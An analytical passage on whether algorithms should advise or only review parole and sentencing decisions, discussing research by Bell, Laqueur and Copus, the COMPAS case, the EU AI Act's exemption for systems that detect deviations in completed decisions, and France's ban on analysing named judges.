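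Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI advice has so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing, and they found no sign that judges rely on it too much. Their conclusion doesn't cover parole and is based mostly on old-fashioned tools. The one in the randomised trial, for example, adds up points for nine facts about the defendant. The Pennsylvania system is the only working example they could identify of more advanced machine learning in crime risk assessment. The failure of a nine-item checklist to improve decisions is weak evidence about what a much better model could do.

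Whether people defer to models is also unsettled. In Cowgill's hiring experiment, screeners agreed with the model much more often when they knew what it had recommended. Judges may defer less than recruiters because they trust their own judgment more, or because a recruiter cares less about one application than a judge does about one case. A board that introduced forecasts would have to find out whether its commissioners behaved more like judges or recruiters.

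### Two kinds of justice

Bell and colleagues would keep people in charge even if the predictions were excellent. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman. *Codified justice* means applying the same explicit rules to everyone, so that the rules alone determine the result. *Equitable justice* means applying moral principles to the particular facts of each case and explaining the reasons.

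Suppose the rule is to release everyone who has served 25 years and had no write-up in the last five. One man's only write-up was for leaving his work post to help a prisoner having a seizure. The rule keeps him in prison, but a commissioner with discretion can see that this write-up counts in his favour. The same discretion would also let her refuse someone because she dislikes his tattoos. Bell and colleagues want to keep the discretion and use models to find out when commissioners misuse it.

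The first of their three reasons is that people facing punishment should be heard by another human being, even if a model would reach the same result. They quote a man on a probation programme run by an algorithm, who complained, "I can't explain my situation to a computer".

Many people would want a person to hear their case, but a hearing doesn't guarantee that the person listens. Dunn and colleagues could predict most asylum decisions before anyone had testified. A prisoner facing one of California's strictest parole commissioners might gladly give up the hearing for a better chance of going home. Wanting to be heard by a person also doesn't rule out giving that person advice, since a commissioner can look at a forecast and still listen.

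The second reason is that criminal law has several aims. It is supposed to protect the public, punish in proportion to the crime and allow for the possibility that people change. Bell and colleagues think a good judge can balance these aims, whereas a risk score covers only the one easiest to measure.

This argument is stronger for sentencing than for parole in California, where the board is supposed to judge only the risk to public safety, so most of the other aims shouldn't decide the case. But someone still has to decide how much risk is unreasonable. A model might estimate a candidate's risk of committing a violent crime at 5 per cent, but it can't determine whether that is low enough.

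Judges may also balance fewer things than they claim. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, one experiment on bail found that a rule using only two factors best explained the decisions of about three-quarters of participants. American federal courts say they consider up to thirteen factors when deciding whether consumers will confuse two trademarks, but only two seem to matter. If parole commissioners do the same, replacing them would not sacrifice as much careful balancing as Bell and colleagues suggest. But that would also be a good reason to study their decisions, because a board that learned which factors it was ignoring could start to consider them.

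Bell and colleagues' third reason is that human judgment can improve too. They argue that tools like theirs could speed up that improvement, though they call the size of the effect an open question. People who want to replace judges often assume that only algorithms will keep improving.

So far, there is little evidence that using models to correct human decisions has a large effect. Flagging errors did little for the veterans' board, and there is no evidence yet that Project Recon has improved any commissioner's decisions. The Chinese study of broadcast hearings is more encouraging. Models have improved very quickly, for instance in how much of a transcript they can read. Human judgment would have to improve fast to keep up, although this progress doesn't make the models fair.

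### Do the objections to algorithms disappear after the hearing?

Laqueur and Copus make a more practical case for correction. They argue that three common objections to giving judges risk scores are much weaker if a model only selects which decisions get a second review.

One objection to replacing judges' decisions with risk scores is that it could violate *due process*, the right to fair procedures before the state takes away someone's freedom. A judge can tell a defendant that she is jailing him because he committed two assaults last year, whereas a risk score shows only that people with similar records often reoffend. Eric Loomis raised this objection in Wisconsin after a judge consulted his COMPAS risk score when sentencing him. He also complained that he couldn't check the formula because the company that owned it kept it secret. The state's supreme court ruled against him in 2016,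 partly because he could check the data about himself and partly because judges were free to disregard the score.

Laqueur and Copus point out that no one gets a full hearing to decide whether their appeal will be heard. Courts already select cases through fees and brief staff reviews, so selecting them with a model would be no worse.

A model that flags past decisions for review leaves the decisions to people as long as it adds cases to those that would have been reviewed anyway. Suppose a review unit has time to read 200 refusals a year and has always chosen them from prisoners' letters. It starts using a model, finds the flags helpful, and after a few years reads only flagged cases. A man whose letter describes a serious mistake no longer gets a review if his refusal has a degree of error of only 0.3. The model has in effect decided against reviewing his case, and he may never learn why.

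Laqueur and Copus suggest that a court could charge higher filing fees when the model estimates a lower degree of error, to discourage weak appeals while letting confident people pay to overrule the model. But someone whose case involves a factor the model doesn't include would then pay more than others to get a mistake corrected.

The second objection is secrecy. A court that published its model, as Laqueur and Copus propose, would not depend on a company's secret formula. This holds even if reviewers rely heavily on the flags. A published machine-learning model may still be too complicated to understand, but a prisoner's lawyer could run it on the prisoner's case and see which facts lower his place on the list.

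Publication makes the third problem, gaming, more likely. Candidates who know how a risk score works may change whatever facts about themselves they can. Knowing may also affect who applies. Laqueur and Copus imagine a prisoner who would have postponed his hearing because he rightly expected the commissioners to find him unsuitable, but who goes ahead after learning that his risk score is low. The score then misleads the commissioners, because the model was trained on people who applied without knowing their scores. Candidates gain much less by gaming a model that only selects cases for review, since a careful reviewer will probably reject a weak case.

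But a flag helps a prisoner more if reviewers tend to agree with it. Suppose they reverse 40 per cent of the refusals they know to be flagged and would reverse 20 per cent of the same files without a flag. Once a file is opened, the flag then doubles the prisoner's chance of a reversal, so it becomes worthwhile to take ten easy courses just to resemble the people the board usually releases. Solove and Matsumi say that people often review a model's output badly, and this applies to reviewers as much as to judges.

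The due-process and gaming arguments therefore hold only if reviewers treat a flag as just a reason to open a file. Hiding flagged files among randomly chosen ones would help with gaming. To protect people the model overlooks, the unit would also have to reserve some time for prisoners' letters.

### Where the two views agree

Supporters of prediction and supporters of correction disagree less than it seems. Bell and colleagues say their approach is useless for decisions where society prefers to apply a rule by rote, and they let society decide which those are. Ludwig and Mullainathan think predicting reoffending suits bail better than sentencing. Laqueur and Copus don't expect outcome models to help with questions such as whether someone broke a contract. All of them could accept that a model should have a larger role when a decision is simple and frequent and has one clear aim that can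 be measured afterwards.

It also matters whether a later correction can undo the harm. Bell and colleagues accept that a review comes too late once a police officer has used force. They include bail hearings among the clearest uses for their approach, but a defendant who spends a week in jail may lose his job before anyone reads his file. Advice before the decision seems better for bail. A refusal of parole in California takes months to become final, so a reviewer has time to prevent most of the harm.

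A parole board could also do both, with commissioners seeing a forecast before they decide, as in Pennsylvania, and reviewers looking at the decisions afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a well-regulated system of this kind shows exactly when a person overrode the algorithm. Reviewers could start with candidates who were refused parole despite a low-risk forecast, and ask the commissioner what she saw that the forecast didn't account for.

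The disadvantage is that the forecast would influence the board's decisions. Laqueur and Copus's plan to keep retraining their model assumes that people decide without an algorithm's guidance. If commissioners usually follow the forecast, a decision model trained on their rulings will partly copy the forecast. When the forecast wrongly rates a group of candidates as dangerous and the commissioners refuse them, those refusals will look normal, so the reviewers will have no reason to open the files.

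## Is a corrective purpose enough to make a system acceptable?

A parole board could use the same model to give its commissioners forecasts and to check their decisions later. If correcting decisions deserves lighter rules than advising on them, a regulator needs a way to tell which the board is doing. European Union law makes this distinction, but France rejects it for research that uses judges' names and forbids both forecasting and correction there.

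### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, allows "high-risk" systems but sets extra requirements for them, such as accuracy and human oversight. An annex lists the uses that count as high-risk, including marking exams, hiring, deciding on benefits or asylum, assessing whether someone will reoffend and helping judges apply the law.

Article 6(3), as published on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, exempts some systems on that list from these duties on four grounds. Three cover systems that do a narrow procedural task, prepare for an assessment, or improve the result of work that a person has finished. The remaining ground is very close to what Bell and colleagues call reconsideration. It covers a system meant "to detect decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns", as long as the system isn't meant to replace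 or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The Act's preamble gives the example of checking a teacher's grades for anomalies.

In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission interprets this to mean that the official must have completed every step of the assessment before the system analyses it. The system may compare the result with earlier decisions, but it may not infer from them which criteria matter and then use those criteria to suggest a different result. A person must then reconsider the case thoroughly, including whatever the original official took into account. To make that possible, the Commission wants the system to give information about any discrepancy it flags.

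Under this reading, a system's classification depends heavily on when it is used. Suppose a benefits office runs software that flags suspicious applications, and a case handler decides what to do about each one. The Commission classes this as high-risk because a flag can delay a claim or lead to its refusal. If the office instead runs software on last year's completed files to find inconsistent decisions, the system can be exempt, even though a reviewer who learns of a deviation may replace the original decision. By contrast, a system that merely "improves" finished work must leave everyone's rights unchanged.

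The guidelines are a draft and would not be binding even in final form, since the EU's Court of Justice has final authority. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

### Which models would qualify?

California's parole board is a useful test case, although European law doesn't bind California. Bell and colleagues' nearest-neighbour tool would fit the draft fairly well, because it shows reviewers how the board treated similar candidates and lets them draw their own conclusions.

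Laqueur and Copus's ranking is harder to classify. Their model learns from past rulings how much each fact counts, then gives a refused candidate a predicted probability of a grant, say 0.9. The Commission allows a system to analyse or predict how officials usually decide, and 0.9 is such a prediction. But a reviewer could easily read it as "this should have been a grant". The model would then have inferred criteria from old decisions and, in effect, proposed a new decision.

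A system also loses the exemption if it profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability or likely behaviour. An outcome model that estimates whether a refused candidate would have committed another crime plainly profiles the candidate, even if a reviewer consults it months after the hearing. A decision model predicts the board's behaviour, so its developers could argue that it doesn't evaluate the candidate. The Commission seems open to this argument, because it accepts reviews of completed benefit and asylum files, which are full of personal data. The argument might still fail, since the model sorts candidates by their personal histories.

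If the exemption succeeds, it will favour decision models over outcome models. This is awkward because a decision model can't identify the people harmed by a bias that nearly all commissioners share, and comparing decisions with later outcomes is one of the few ways to find them.

The profiling rule also protects the people who make the decisions. In one of the Commission's examples, a company looks for departures from its usual hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. This profiles the recruiters, so the company can't use the exemption. The Commission's example of an exempt benefits review likewise excludes evaluating staff for their annual appraisals. An organisation may still do these things, but it has to follow the high-risk rules.

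Reconnaissance, the study of a whole body of decisions, should be easier to accept. The Commission leaves an analysis of trends in education off the high-risk list because nobody uses the results to make decisions about individual students.

Looking for racial bias requires data on race, which European law specially protects. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces amendments to the Act that leave Article 6(3) unchanged but add an Article 4a. The new article lets providers and users of AI systems process such data when strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and requires them to delete it afterwards. It covers bias in AI systems, so it is doubtful whether a researcher could rely on it to look for bias in a parole board that uses no AI.

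### Who checks the stated purpose?

The provider, usually the company that built the system, decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasons beforehand and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the reasons and penalise a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

The European Commission determines a system's intended purpose from everything the provider publishes about it, including manuals and advertising. A line in the terms of service forbidding high-risk uses won't exempt a company whose sales material promotes them. A company also can't split its product into a module that flags and a module that recommends, then call each one harmless, because modules that jointly influence a decision count as one system. Requiring a person to approve the output isn't enough for an exemption either.

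The Act also covers later changes of use. Suppose a board buys exempt software for reviewing refusals, then starts giving the software's predictions to commissioners before hearings. If the new purpose makes the system high-risk, the board takes on the legal duties of a provider. This rule is sensible, but it works only if someone notices the change. High-risk systems must be able to log their use automatically, but exempt systems need not, so there may be fewer records to show that a board no longer qualifies for the exemption.

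Nobody has yet tested any of this in practice. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

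### The French ban

In March 2019, France passed a law that made court decisions available online for free but restricted their use. JURIST's *New France law bans use of analytics to determine judge behavior* (2019) translates the law as barring anyone from reusing judges' identities "with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting" their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison.

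The words "or effect" mean that good intentions are no defence. A researcher who uses judges' names to find those who rule arbitrarily breaks the law, as does a lawyer who uses them to forecast a judge's next ruling.

Supporters of France's ban on analytics of judges' decisions had several reasons. McCann FitzGerald's *France Bans Analytics of Judges' Decisions* says the ban aimed to limit forum-shopping, in which litigants try to get their case in front of a favourable judge. Legal Futures' *French law banning naming of judges "will not stop analytics"* reports that judges were alarmed by public information suggesting that some of them routinely rejected asylum applications, and demanded that statistical analysis exclude them. Shefet (2020), in *Profiling of judges*, also discusses the judge as an institution. French courts traditionally issue rulings as a single body and publish no dissents,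 so ranking individual judges conflicts with how the courts present their rulings.

Forum-shopping is unfair because richer litigants can pay for better analysis. But it requires litigants to have some control over who hears their case, and a court could reduce that control by assigning cases at random. The asylum statistics are a poor reason for secrecy, because if one judge rejects nearly everyone and a colleague doesn't, applicants suffer from the difference whether or not anyone publishes it.

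Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019) reports that the ban was partly a response to a machine-learning comparison of asylum judges that had found large discrepancies. Corrective use is supposed to produce this kind of evidence. The article also objects that the ban's wording covers traditional legal scholarship. A professor who compares how two named judges interpret the same statute is analysing their professional practices, even without a computer.

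Hong's best evidence of noise in California came from reshuffling hearings among commissioners, which required knowing who had heard each case. A French researcher who ran the same test on published judgments, using the judges' names, would risk prison. Laqueur and Copus's ranking might still be legal because it leaves out the judge's name. The method the ban restricts most is therefore the one that reveals differences between judges. Because the ban covers the reuse of published data, it probably restricts outsiders more than the courts' own managers, even though managers have more power over a judge's career.

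French lawyers, according to Legal Futures, soon asked for similar protection for themselves.

### How a review tool becomes an advice tool

A model built to review past decisions can also be used to recommend new ones without retraining. For example, the case entered on Bell and colleagues' early map of similar hearings could be that of a man the board refused last week or one a commissioner will see this afternoon.

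The change might happen in small steps that are each easy to defend. Commissioners might first ask to see why reviewers flagged their decisions, and then ask to check a decision before announcing it, which would save everyone a review. A year later, the prediction might be in the folder that each commissioner reads before the hearing.

Something similar happened with COMPAS, the risk assessment in the Loomis case. In its 2016 ruling, the Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that the developer had designed COMPAS to help the state's corrections department place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. Judges had begun to consult it when sentencing. The court let them continue, but required written warnings and ruled that the scores must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It is hard to check whether judges obey, because a judge swayed by a high score can give other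 reasons for a long sentence.

COMPAS scores spread to sentencing because they already existed and other officials had a use for them. COMPAS is an outcome model and was never meant for reviewing past decisions, but the same thing could happen with a review tool.

A corrective system can also have a conflicting purpose even if its purpose never drifts. The Board of Veterans' Appeals checked decisions exactly as it had announced, but the same reviews produced its official accuracy score, so the Board had a reason to prefer that they find few errors.

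### What do officials do when they know they are watched?

Suppose 100 candidates each have a predicted probability of parole of 0.3, and the board flags every decision with a degree of error above 0.5. Each grant has a degree of error of 0.7 and is flagged, while a refusal has only 0.3. A commissioner can therefore avoid flags by refusing all 100, although her colleagues would have released about 30 of them. Deciding this way to protect oneself is called defensive decision-making. In California, where the board grants parole at about a fifth of its hearings, most candidates would probably have a prediction below 0.5, so refusing would usually avoid a flag.

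California's commissioners already have a reason to be cautious about granting parole, since the governor's office reviews every grant but only a few refusals. A tool that flagged only refusals would put some pressure on them to grant parole more often.

There is little evidence on how strongly officials would react. Luo's fieldwork suggests that warnings make Chinese judges conform. The French judges clearly disliked being compared, but this doesn't show that they would have changed their rulings. Being watched can also help, as when women's disadvantage in Chinese civil cases shrank with the spread of live broadcasts. The effects may differ because a judge on camera looks bad if she treats someone unfairly, while a judge with many flags looks bad simply for disagreeing with her colleagues.

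A board could reduce the danger by giving commissioners' names only to independent researchers, who would leave the names out of their published results. Hong's evidence that commissioners differ by more than chance is just as useful to a legislator without the names. This would preserve the evidence that the French ban suppresses and protect individual judges from public rankings.

### Purpose, effects or rules?

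The admissions program at St George's was partly meant to correct inconsistencies between selectors, but it still discriminated, so a corrective purpose is not enough to make a system acceptable. Judging a system by its purpose does have a practical advantage, because a regulator can do it before the system has done anything. Article 6(3) takes roughly this approach.

Systems could instead be judged only by their effects. Pennsylvania's parole forecasts were given as advice before the decision, yet re-arrests seem to have fallen. The veterans' board's error checks had almost no effect. Someone who cared only about results would keep the forecasts and scrap the checks.

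A system's effects come late and are hard to judge. If a board reverses 50 refusals, the number alone doesn't show whether the reversals were right, and a regulator has to decide whether to allow the system before there are any reversals to count. A rule about effects can also be too broad. The French ban applies to anything with the effect of comparing judges, so it covers useful research as well as forum-shopping.

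A third position, which seems the most convincing, is that purpose should count only when an institution has fixed it in rules that outsiders can check. The public cannot check a board's promise to use a model only to correct mistakes. But if the rules deny commissioners access to the model, an auditor can confirm from the access records that they have none. Effects still matter under this view, because they show whether the rules work. The rules should preferably come from a legislature or another outside body, since a board that writes its own rules can change them when they become inconvenient.

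For parole, the rules would have to answer at least these questions:

| Question | Answer that fits correction | Answer that suggests another purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the output? | Independent reviewers | Commissioners about to decide, or their managers |
| When do they see it? | After the decision, while someone can still change it | Before or during the hearing |
| What follows from a flag? | A person rereads the whole file | An automatic reversal, or a mark against the commissioner |
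| Which changes can a review make? | Only those set out in advance, such as reversing a refusal | Whatever suits the board at the time |
| What counts as success? | Outside reviewers find more real mistakes than in random files | Fewer flags, faster hearings or closer agreement with the model |

An auditor could check most of the answers using access logs, appraisal rules and the number of reversals in each direction.

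A wrong answer in the table is a reason to examine a system more closely, but it doesn't prove the system is bad. The Social Security Administration's Insight software shows judges possible errors before they have finished a decision. However, it puts little pressure on them to conform, because it mostly doesn't check their work against their colleagues' practice. The early warning also lets them fix a mistake before it harms anyone. The Commission's draft guidelines would similarly exempt a tool that compares a judge's draft with the case file and points out facts she hasn't addressed, as long as it doesn't suggest how to resolve them.

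The most difficult question is whether a correction may leave someone worse off. Article 6(3) doesn't rule this out, so a review under the exemption could take a benefit away as well as grant one. In Laqueur and Copus's example, half of the flagged rulings were favourable. A parole board that acted on such a list might tell a man he would be released, then keep him in prison because a model had flagged the decision as unusual.

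In many European legal systems, if only the defendant appeals in a criminal case, the higher court can't give him a harsher sentence. A parole board could adopt the same principle and use flags only to reverse refusals of parole.

This would not be neutral, however. Suppose 100 candidates have identical records, and the board releases 70 of them and refuses 30 by chance. If reviewers look only at the refusals and aim for consistency, the board may end up releasing all 100. That is a good result if the 70 releases were right, but if they were mistakes, the review adds 30 more. A legislature could reasonably accept this risk in California, where governors have long looked for mistaken releases, but it should do so openly, because it would be deciding how many people to release as well as how consistently to treat them.
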